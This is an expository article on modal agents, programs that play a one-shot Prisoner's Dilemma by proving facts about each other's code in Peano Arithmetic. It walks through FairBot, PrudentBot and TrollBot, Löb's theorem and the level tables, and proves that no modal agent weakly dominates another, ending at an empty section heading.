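# Why no modal agent does best against every opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

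## Programs that read each other, and how modal agents decide

Modal agents are idealised computer programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. A modal agent picks its move by checking what a standard theory of arithmetic can prove about its opponent's behaviour. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues defined these agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They showed that some modal agents cooperate with each other even when they aren't copies, without any risk of being exploited. They also observed that no modal agent does at least as well as all the others against every opponent.

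### The game, and a program that recognises itself

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither knows the other's choice. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2 | 0 |
| **Play D** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

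Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these same numbers to examine an old argument for cooperating anyway. Anatol Rapoport had put it forward in 1966. Two fully rational players in identical positions will reach the same answer, much as two good students do with the same sum, so each should pick the answer that is better when both pick it. Howard found this unusual, and wanted a model that would avoid the murkier questions about free will and backwards causation. The model replaces people with programs, and each program receives the other's code as data before it moves. (The economist Ken Binmore had suggested something similar: players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.)

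If two programs each decide by running the other's code, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another. A time limit lets them finish but doesn't ensure that they cooperate. Howard considers programs that simulate the opponent for N steps, copy its move if it has finished by then, and otherwise defect. Two of these with the same N both run out of steps, so both defect.

A cruder approach does work. Howard wrote a program in 37 lines of BASIC that recognises its own text, and proposed a player that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Barasz and colleagues call this player CliqueBot. To make the comparison, the program needs access to its own text, which it gets by a trick called quining, in which the second half of the program stores a copy of the first half as data. If five CliqueBots and five players that always defect each meet every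 other player once, the defectors finish with 9 points each and the CliqueBots with 13. Preston McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished paper of 1984.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the underlying concept and Moshe Tennenholtz with making it formal. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, treats the choice of program as a move in a larger game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that larger game, so that no player can gain by submitting different code. Two CliqueBots form one. If both players submit the program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Tennenholtz extends the construction to any finite game, and shows that programs can sustain any outcome of the players'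 strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

CliqueBot's weakness is that trivial differences in code stop it from cooperating. As Howard noted, anyone can produce a new type by adding a few spaces to one line, which leads to a population of near-identical programs that cooperate with their own type and defect against the others. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but would then have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation. Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that could work out for itself whether an unfamiliar program was safe to cooperate with. Their agents look for proofs because simulation leads to a regress.

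### What arithmetic can prove about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be coded as numbers. A claim like "this program outputs C on that input" is therefore a claim about numbers, and PA can sometimes prove it. PA can also prove some claims about what PA itself proves, since these can be coded in the same way. Logicians write □φ for "PA proves φ". For two agents X and Y, X(Y) is the move X makes when it plays Y. When used as a formula, X(Y) means that X cooperates with Y, so □X(Y) means that PA proves that X cooperates with Y.

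The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives the theory PA+1. Like PA, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, and adding that as an axiom gives PA+2, and so on. In general, PA+n is PA plus the axiom ¬□…□⊥, which has n boxes.

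The agents depend on this distinction. DefectBot, for example, is a program that always defects. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that no such proof exists. As a result, PA alone may be unable to prove what a program will do if the program acts on the absence of a proof.

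The other tool is Löb's theorem:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Löb showed that PA proves this formula only when it also proves φ itself, even though everything PA proves is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces this theorem to a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves Henkin's sentence, whereas PA does not prove Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability.

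The Open Logic Project (2026), an open textbook, introduces the proof with a bogus demonstration that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then Santa Claus exists, by X itself. That reasoning has just established that if X is true then Santa Claus exists, which is X. So X is true, and Santa Claus exists. With truth this is a paradox. With provability in its place, and with the help of the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ, it becomes a sound proof:

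1. By a standard construction there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. Suppose □B. Then PA proves B, hence PA proves □B → φ. PA also proves □B, because it can check its own proofs. Putting these together, PA proves φ. All of this reasoning goes through inside PA, so PA proves □B → □φ.
3. By assumption PA proves □φ → φ, so it proves □B → φ.
4. But □B → φ is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, therefore it proves □B, and therefore it proves φ.

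Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, adds the box and Löb's principle to ordinary propositional logic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures exactly what PA can prove, in these terms, about its own provability. Unlike arithmetic, GL is decidable, which means a computer can always determine whether GL proves a given formula.

### Four agents

CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. As formulas, for any opponent X:

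- CB(X) ↔ ⊤
- DB(X) ↔ ⊥

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

- FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable. FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself. This is less obvious, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and mutual defection at first seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation. The definition gives FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB), so FB(FB) is a Henkin sentence. PA proves the half □FB(FB) → FB(FB), so by Löb's theorem it proves FB(FB), and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished draft.

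That proof relies on the players being identical, which makes FairBot look more like CliqueBot than it is. Suppose instead that two programmers have written FairBot separately, in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By definition, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B, so both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't require them to have the same source code. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, within limits, and still cooperate.

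A literal FairBot would have to search through infinitely many proofs before concluding that none shows its opponent cooperates. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore let their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists. Without an oracle, a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length N still cooperates with itself if N is large enough, because Löb's theorem has a counterpart for proofs of bounded length.

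FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when defecting would have earned 3 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues argue that this may seem virtuous because the word "cooperate" tempts readers to treat every opponent as a person. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. One can write the payoffs so that the cold virus, which could mutate into something worse but won't, plays the part of CooperateBot. Nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by spreading it to friends. The argument holds as long as the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Someone who cared about the welfare of viruses would have different payoffs and would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

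PrudentBot collects the extra point. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot *and* PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot:

- PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it, so the formula needs only one kind of box. The clause about DefectBot tests whether X's cooperation depends on its opponent. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

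FairBot passes PrudentBot's test. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥, so FairBot defects if PA is consistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, and the Löbian argument above shows that both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PB(DB) reduces to □⊥ too and so PrudentBot passes its own test. If the test used PA instead of PA+1, PA would have to prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The modified PrudentBot would therefore defect against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

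### The general definition

PrudentBot and FairBot belong to a much larger class. A modal agent X is one for which there is a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ( Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ) ).

The agent's move thus depends on how the opponent plays against it and against certain third parties. FairBot uses no third parties, and PrudentBot uses only DefectBot. Two restrictions keep the definition from being circular.

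The formula φ must be *fully modalized*, which means that every mention of a move stands inside a box. A modal agent therefore reacts to what PA proves about its opponent's moves, not to the moves themselves. Without the boxes, one agent could be defined to copy its opponent's move and another to do the opposite, and no pair of moves would satisfy both definitions. If both agents copied their opponent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit. Van der Hoek and colleagues look for consistent solutions among strategies that respond to each other's output. Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases there are several solutions, or none.

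The remaining restriction is *rank*. An agent of rank 0 refers to no third parties, and an agent of rank k refers only to agents of rank lower than k. DefectBot has rank 0, so PrudentBot, which refers to it, has rank 1. If two agents could each mention the other in their definitions, working out what either does might never end. Ranks prevent this because every chain of references must end when the rank falls at each step.

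To cooperate provably with FairBot and also gain the extra point by defecting against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, a modal agent has to look at how its opponents treat third parties. Let X be any agent of rank 0, meaning one that does not look at third parties, with formula φ. Against CooperateBot its move is φ(⊤). Against FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that X does, its move is φ(□X(FB)). Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves □X(FB), so φ(□X(FB)) is equivalent to φ(⊤), and X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

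Under the two restrictions, any match between modal agents has exactly one outcome. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives an equation of the form p ↔ A(p), where p is the statement that X cooperates with Y and every p in A(p) is inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every such equation has a solution that does not contain p, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥. Matches against lower-ranked third parties are solved first, and their results are substituted into the main equation.

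### Working out a match by levels

In practice nobody needs to find proofs to settle a match. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online tutorial, compares the alternative to using truth tables in ordinary logic. For matches between modal agents it comes down to filling in a table whose columns are levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not" work within each level. The box has one rule:

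> □φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower level.

At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every statement that starts with a box holds there, including □⊥. We can think of level 0 as an imaginary world where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not; at level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. In reality all these theories are consistent, so reality lies above every level, and a formula's true value is the one its row finally settles on.

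Take FairBot against DefectBot. FairBot's formula is FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB), and DefectBot never cooperates, so DB(FB) is ⊥ and FairBot's move is □⊥.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB(FB), i.e. ⊥ | false | false | false | false | false |
| FB(DB), i.e. □⊥ | **true** | false | false | false | false |

At level 0, □⊥ holds because there is no lower level. At level 1 and above, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at level 0. FairBot therefore defects, and both players get 1.

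PrudentBot against CooperateBot takes a little more work. Put CooperateBot into PrudentBot's formula:

PB(CB) ↔ □CB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)).

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so CB(PB) and CB(DB) are both ⊤. The part before the "and" becomes □⊤, which always holds, so we can drop it. The part after it becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬¬□⊥, and therefore to □⊥, the whole formula reduces to □□⊥.

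| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | **true** | false | false | false | false |
| PB(CB), i.e. □□⊥ | **true** | **true** | false | false | false |

Each extra box delays the drop to "false" by one level. PrudentBot defects and gets 3, and CooperateBot gets 0.

The method also handles self-reference. When FairBot plays itself, the formula is p ↔ □p. At level 0, p is true because □p is true. At level 1, p is true because it was true at level 0. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so both copies cooperate. This is Löb's theorem again, in a form that is easy to check by hand.

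The tables also show how strong a theory must be to predict a match. The axiom that PA+n adds to PA is false below level n and true from level n upwards, and PA+n proves a formula of this kind exactly when the formula holds at every level from n upwards. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. It takes PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

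**Every match between modal agents is decided in this way by some PA+n.** A boxed statement can change from true to false as the levels rise, but it can never change back, because if the statement inside the box fails at one level, the boxed statement is false at all higher levels. A match involves only finitely many boxed statements, so they have all stopped changing by some level n. Both moves are then settled, and PA+n proves what they are. LaVictoire and colleagues point this out for the agents in their paper, and the argument covers modal agents generally. It does not cover all programs, since some agents make moves that no PA+n settles. For modal agents, the argument also makes the calculation mechanical, and Barasz and colleagues had a computer program check their results.

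### Behaviour, not wording

Modal agents respond only to what an opponent does, not to how its code is written. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats any two behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. A modal agent's formula uses no information about an opponent except its moves. If PA proves that two opponents' moves agree, GL allows either move to replace the other in the formula, even inside boxes, without changing the result.

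CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. It cooperates with itself but not with a copy that has an unused clause added, even though the two programs behave identically.

Definitions that look quite different can also describe the same agent. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several conditions for fair play that turn out to be equivalent. James Payor's, for instance, has an agent F cooperate with X if PA proves that *if* F provably cooperates, then X cooperates:

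F(X) ↔ □(□F(X) → X(F)).

This program is equivalent to FairBot, though it seems to ask for less because X only has to cooperate on a condition. Suppose F(X) holds. The statement on the right begins with a box, so PA can verify that it holds, which gives □F(X). Since PA proves both F(X) and the conditional, it also proves X(F), which gives □X(F). Conversely, if PA proves X(F), it also proves the conditional, so F(X) holds. Therefore F(X) ↔ □X(F), which is FairBot's formula, and every modal opponent makes the same move against both programs.

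### Why one might hope for a best agent

A player has to choose which agent in this class to submit. The usual standard for a choice that is safe whatever the opponent does is *weak dominance*. Agent X weakly dominates agent Y if X scores at least as much as Y against every opponent and more against at least one. An agent that weakly dominated every agent that behaves differently from it would be the one to submit, and the player would not need to know anything about the other players.

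The four agents so far make this look achievable. Each entry below is the score of the agent on the left against the agent at the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these opponents PrudentBot weakly dominates the other three, and no agent can improve on its scores. No agent gets more than 3 from CooperateBot or more than 1 from DefectBot, and none gets more than 2 from FairBot or PrudentBot, since neither is exploitable. According to Arbital's online explainer *Modal combat*, an ideal player should never be exploited, should cooperate wherever mutual cooperation is possible, and should exploit wherever exploitation is possible. PrudentBot does all of this in this small field. *Modal combat* also states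 without qualification that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is true in the table but false over the whole class of modal agents.

Howard suspected that there might be no best program for all populations of opponents. This is true both of programs in general and of modal agents, but for different reasons. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that reads the other player's code, defects if it finds X, and cooperates with everything else. Some other program then does better than X against that opponent. This argument does not rule out a best modal agent, because modal agents cannot recognise X by its text and can respond only to how it behaves. There is still no best modal agent, because an agent's behaviour includes how it treats third parties, and an opponent can reward or punish it for that.

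## The proof that no modal agent weakly dominates another

TrollBot is the simplest modal agent that rewards or punishes its opponent for how it treats someone else. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

- TB(X) ↔ □X(DB)

How X plays against TrollBot makes no difference to TrollBot's move. Barasz and colleagues say that nobody would write such an agent to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma, but TrollBot and DefectBot are enough to show that no agent is best against every opponent.

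Suppose an agent X defects against DefectBot. PA proves only true statements, so it doesn't prove that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects against X, and X scores at most 1. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. So CooperateBot does better than X against TrollBot.

Now suppose X cooperates with DefectBot. X scores 0 in that match, whereas DefectBot scores 1 against a copy of itself, so DefectBot does better than X against this opponent.

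To do at least as well as both constant agents against every opponent, X would need at least 1 point from DefectBot and at least 2 from TrollBot, and it can't get both. The argument uses only the fact that X makes a definite move against DefectBot, so X doesn't have to be modal. A player who could submit any program, including one that recognises TrollBot by its text, would face the same choice.

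TrollBot also shows that two of Arbital's requirements for an ideal player conflict. An agent that is never exploited must defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot won't cooperate with that agent. Yet mutual cooperation with TrollBot is possible, since CooperateBot achieves it.

### From the constant agents to any pair

The TrollBot argument rules out a single best agent, but not dominance between particular agents. If PrudentBot weakly dominated FairBot, a player could still discard FairBot. Barasz and colleagues make a stronger claim that excludes this too, though they don't prove it in the paper. They claim that for any modal agents X and Y, either the two make the same moves against all modal agents, or some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.

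Suppose X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W. We want a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Z will be a *judge*, an agent whose move depends on how its opponent plays against a third agent. TrollBot, for example, is a judge whose third agent is DefectBot.

An obvious plan is for Z to cooperate with any opponent that PA proves to treat W as X does. The trouble is that PA may be too weak to prove what X does. But for every match between modal agents there is some PA+n that settles both moves, so we can choose an n for which PA+n proves X's move against W. Write Aₙ for the axiom ¬□…□⊥ (n boxes) that PA+n adds to PA; A₀ is just ¬⊥, so PA+0 is PA. As in PrudentBot's formula, the axiom can go inside the box as a condition. For every opponent V:

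- if X cooperates with W, let Z(V) ↔ □(Aₙ → V(W));
- if X defects against W, let Z(V) ↔ □(Aₙ → ¬V(W)).

Z is a modal agent. Its formula mentions only one of the opponent's moves, V(W), which appears inside a box. Z's rank is one higher than W's. Z never refers to itself, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

Z cooperates with X because we chose n so that PA+n proves X's move against W.

We show that Z defects against Y, first in the case where X cooperates with W and Y defects against W. If Z cooperated with Y, PA would prove Aₙ → Y(W). Everything PA proves is true, and Aₙ is true, so Y would cooperate with W. But Y defects against W, so Z defects against Y. The case where X defects and Y cooperates works the same way, with ¬Y(W) in place of Y(W).

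That step relied on the truth of Aₙ. A₁ is true because PA is consistent. If A₂ were false, PA would prove its own inconsistency, but PA proves no falsehoods. Repeating this reasoning shows that A₃, A₄ and so on are true.

We can now turn these moves into scores:

| | Z's move | Score if the agent cooperates | Score if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | C | 2 | 3 |
| **Y** | D | 0 | 1 |

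X gets at least 2 from Z and Y gets at most 1, whatever X and Y do in these matches, so Y does not weakly dominate X. The same argument works with X and Y swapped, which gives another judge from which Y gets at least 2 and X gets at most 1. So neither agent weakly dominates the other.

This recipe produces TrollBot as the judge when X is CooperateBot and Y and W are both DefectBot. PA alone proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so n is 0 and the formula simplifies to □V(DB).

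The proof requires that some PA+n prove what X does against W, but what Y does against W need only be true, not provable. Y can therefore be any program, modal or not, so no program weakly dominates a modal agent if the two play differently against some modal opponent.

### Choosing n

We can find a suitable n from the match between X and W. Once we have solved for the agents' moves, X(W) is a formula with no variables. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (Čačić and Kovač, 2013) cites a standard result that any such formula is equivalent, in provability logic, to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not". If the longest string of boxes in this combination has n boxes, PA+n disproves every one of the pieces, and a truth table then gives the value of the whole. Any larger n also works, because PA+n proves everything that the theories below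 it prove.

PrudentBot and FairBot show why the choice matters. The two agents differ against CooperateBot, with which FairBot cooperates while PrudentBot defects. To reward FairBot we can use n = 0, since PA proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. The judge is

Z(V) ↔ □V(CB),

and it gives FairBot at least 2 and PrudentBot at most 1. PrudentBot therefore does not dominate FairBot over the whole class of modal agents.

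For the judge that rewards PrudentBot, the formula is □(Aₙ → ¬V(CB)). We already know that PB(CB) is equivalent to □□⊥, which is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on. The judge cooperates with PrudentBot only if the statement inside the box is true at every level:

| Statement inside the box | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Judge's move against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
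| n = 0: ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true | D |
| n = 1: ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ | true | false | true | true | D |
| n = 2: ¬□□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ | true | true | true | true | **C** |

With n = 0 or n = 1, the judge would defect against PrudentBot, the agent it was meant to reward, because its theory is too weak to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. With n = 2, it cooperates with PrudentBot. It still defects against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and no sound theory, however strong, can prove otherwise.

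### Agents that make the same moves

There is a loose end. Two modal agents can make the same move against every opponent and still get different treatment. Let N be an agent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent:

N(V) ↔ □⊥.

PA is consistent, so N defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. But PA can't prove that N defects, because that would prove PA's own consistency. A judge with the formula □¬V(DB) cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 3, and defects against N, which gets 1. If no other opponent gave N a higher payoff than DefectBot, DefectBot would weakly dominate N, and the claim that no modal agent weakly dominates another would be false.

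Some opponents do favour N, and the level tables show how to find one. DefectBot's move, ⊥, and N's move, □⊥, differ only at level 0. An opponent that checks only that level can therefore cooperate with N and defect against DefectBot, or do the reverse.

The same idea works for any modal agents X and Y whose moves against some modal agent W have different values at some level k. Say X(W) is true at level k and Y(W) is false there. Since each Aₙ first becomes true at level n, k is the only level where Aₖ holds and Aₖ₊₁ fails. Consider the judge

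Z(V) ↔ □((Aₖ ∧ ¬Aₖ₊₁) → V(W)).

At every level except k, the implication holds automatically because its left side is false. The judge's move therefore depends only on whether V(W) is true at level k, so it cooperates with X and defects against Y. Replacing V(W) with ¬V(W) gives a judge that does the reverse. Both judges rely on a false assumption, since Aₖ₊₁ is actually true. This makes them even odder than TrollBot, but they meet the definition of a modal agent.

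In the remaining case, X(W) and Y(W) agree at every level for every modal agent W. PA then proves that X and Y make the same moves against all modal agents. A modal opponent's formula depends on nothing else about X and Y, so every modal opponent makes the same move against both, and X and Y score the same against each one.

This completes the proof that any two modal agents either score the same against every modal opponent, or each outscores the other against some modal opponent.

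### An ordering with nothing in it

Game theorists use dominance to pick a best option or, where there is none, to narrow the choice by discarding any option that another dominates.

Dominance doesn't help a player choose among modal agents. No agent is dominant, and none is dominated, not even CooperateBot, which gives 3 points to anyone who defects against it. Discarding dominated agents would therefore leave the whole class to choose from.

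This is why Barasz and colleagues conclude in their 2014 paper that any "nontrivial and nonvacuous" concept of optimality must be weaker than total dominance. Requiring an agent to dominate every other agent is vacuous because no agent does, and requiring only that no other agent dominate it is trivial because every agent qualifies. The paper lists as an open problem whether some natural definition of optimality among modal agents is neither vacuous nor trivial. It also cites two precedents from economics, by Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992, who reached impossibility results about optimal play for Turing machines (idealised computers) that can read each other's code.

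The result depends on counting every modal agent as a possible opponent. PrudentBot did best in the earlier score table only because none of the four opponents there is a judge that punishes it. If TrollBot is added, PrudentBot no longer dominates CooperateBot. Standards that give some opponents more weight than others need not fail in this way, but they require a reason for the weights.

### What it means to beat an agent

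In this theorem, Y beats X if Y scores higher against some opponent Z than X does. The two scores come from separate matches, and Z doesn't have to outscore X in its match with X.

PrudentBot is unexploitable, so no opponent ever outscores it in their match. But it can still score less against an opponent than another agent would. When PrudentBot plays TrollBot, both defect and get 1 each, whereas CooperateBot would get 2 against TrollBot.

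Readers discussed this distinction when Barasz and colleagues announced their result online. One commenter said that an agent can't get more points than PrudentBot one-to-one but can try to do better against everybody else. Another said that finishing ahead of PrudentBot and scoring well can conflict. Suppose ten copies of your agent and one PrudentBot all play each other, and your agent could achieve mutual cooperation with PrudentBot. If your agent defects against it instead, each copy loses 1 point and PrudentBot loses 10, so your agent improves its position relative to PrudentBot but lowers its own score. Weak dominance ignores such relative gains because it compares an agent's score with what another agent would have scored, not with what the opponent scored.

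The same discussion noted that any program X can be made to look good by filling the field with "ServantOfX" programs, which recognise X's source code, cooperate with it, and defect against everyone else. Modal agents can't recognise source code, but a modal agent can still single out X from a finite list of k modal rivals, provided each rival plays differently from X against some modal agent. For each rival, we can build the judge that cooperates with X and defects against that rival. Joining the judges' formulas with "and" then gives one modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against all k rivals.

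If a tournament where everyone plays everyone else once includes enough copies of this joint judge, X will finish ahead of every rival on the list. Each copy gives X a lead of at least 1 point over each rival. X can fall behind a rival by at most 3k points in the k matches that each of them plays against the other non-judges, so more than 3k copies of the judge are enough. The argument works when X is CooperateBot or when one of the rivals is PrudentBot.

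No single modal judge can distinguish X from *all* its possible rivals in this way. Its formula mentions only finitely many third agents, so the judge may treat a rival as X if the two play differently only against an agent the formula doesn't mention. X still doesn't dominate any rival, because each rival does better than X against at least one opponent, and that opponent can be different for each rival.

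### Which games the argument covers

The logical half of the proof, in which Z cooperates with X and defects against Y, makes no use of the payoffs. They enter only when we translate those moves into scores. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the payoffs of a general Prisoner's Dilemma as

T > R > P > S,

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. For the numbers here these are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

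We don't know what X and Y will do when they play Z, so the proof has to work for every combination of their moves. X's worst payoff against a cooperator must exceed Y's best payoff against a defector:

min(T, R) > max(P, S).

In other words, an agent must do better when its opponent cooperates than when its opponent defects, whatever move the agent makes in each case. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this condition reduces to R > P, which is part of the definition, so the theorem holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma, not only the one with these payoffs.

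Other games with two moves per player give mixed results:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Worst payoff against C | Best payoff against D | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| **Matching Pennies** (player who wants a match) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

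In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each chooses whether to swerve (C) or drive on (D). If both drive on, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. So, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a driver should swerve if the other won't. But each driver is still better off when the other swerves, by enough to satisfy the condition. The general proof therefore applies unchanged, and no modal agent weakly dominates another in Chicken.

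In a Stag Hunt, each hunter goes after a stag (C) or a hare (D). Catching the stag takes both hunters and earns each of them 2 points. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but gets nothing for hunting the stag alone. The condition fails because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so a judge can't punish Y by hunting a hare if Y is hunting one too.

The failure matters because some modal agents do weakly dominate others in this game. An agent that always hunts hares gets exactly 1 against every opponent. FairBot hunts the stag if and only if PA proves that its opponent does too. It never hunts the stag alone, so it never gets less than 1, and it gets 2 against a copy of itself. FairBot therefore weakly dominates the hare hunter, which a player can safely discard.

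The Stag Hunt still has no best agent, because the TrollBot argument still works. Here TrollBot hunts the stag only with agents that PA proves would hunt the stag alongside the permanent hare hunter. An agent that would hunt the stag alongside the hare hunter gets 0 from that match, when it could have had 1. An agent that wouldn't gets at most 1 from TrollBot, while the agent that always hunts stags gets 2. So a game can have no best agent even when some agents weakly dominate others. Suppose we change the payoffs so that hunting hares together is worse than hunting them alone, for example to 3 for a shared stag, 2 for hunting hares alone, 1 for hunting hares together and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Then the condition holds and the dominance ordering is empty again.

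Matching Pennies breaks the condition more thoroughly. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Neither choice by an opponent is good for a player in itself, because the result depends on the player's own choice too. A judge can't reward X by playing heads, because that helps only if X also plays heads (or tails, if X wins on a mismatch).

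*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of modal agents to any finite game by giving each agent one formula per available move and requiring that exactly one formula hold. It then proves that for any finite set of modal agents playing one side of Matching Pennies, some modal agent on the other side defeats them all. The proof starts with PerseveranceBot, which at each level plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous level. Every modal opponent eventually settles on one move, and from then on PerseveranceBot wins. PerseveranceBot isn't modal, because it never stops adjusting. But a version that stops adjusting after some level N is modal, and if N is large enough, it defeats every agent in the set.

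Choosing an agent at random doesn't help much. There are only countably many modal agents, so any random choice puts nearly all of its probability on some finite set of them, and the other player can submit an agent that defeats every agent in that set. The game between modal agents therefore has no Nash equilibrium, although ordinary Matching Pennies has one, in which both players toss a fair coin. Modal agents can't play that equilibrium because each agent's own move is deterministic. If they could randomise their moves, they could play it.

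PerseveranceBot also suggests how to build a judge for Matching Pennies. As before, the judge tests how its opponent treats W. If the opponent treats W as X does, the judge plays the losing reply to the opponent's settled move, and otherwise it plays the winning reply. X then wins against the judge and Y loses. So in this game too, if two agents play differently against some third agent, neither dominates the other, but the judge has to choose its move based on its opponent's move instead of giving a fixed reward.

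## Agents that reward and punish, match by match

The general proof gives only bounds on what two agents score against a judge. Working through the matches gives exact scores, which show how far Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is from the truth.

The two judges that separate these agents both look at conduct toward CooperateBot, and they need names:

- J+(V) ↔ □V(CB)
- J−(V) ↔ □(¬□□⊥ → ¬V(CB))

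J+ cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. J− cooperates if PA+2 proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. Each agent's move depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's move against CooperateBot, so an opponent can defect against J+ or J− without affecting that agent's move.

### PrudentBot and FairBot against J+ and J−

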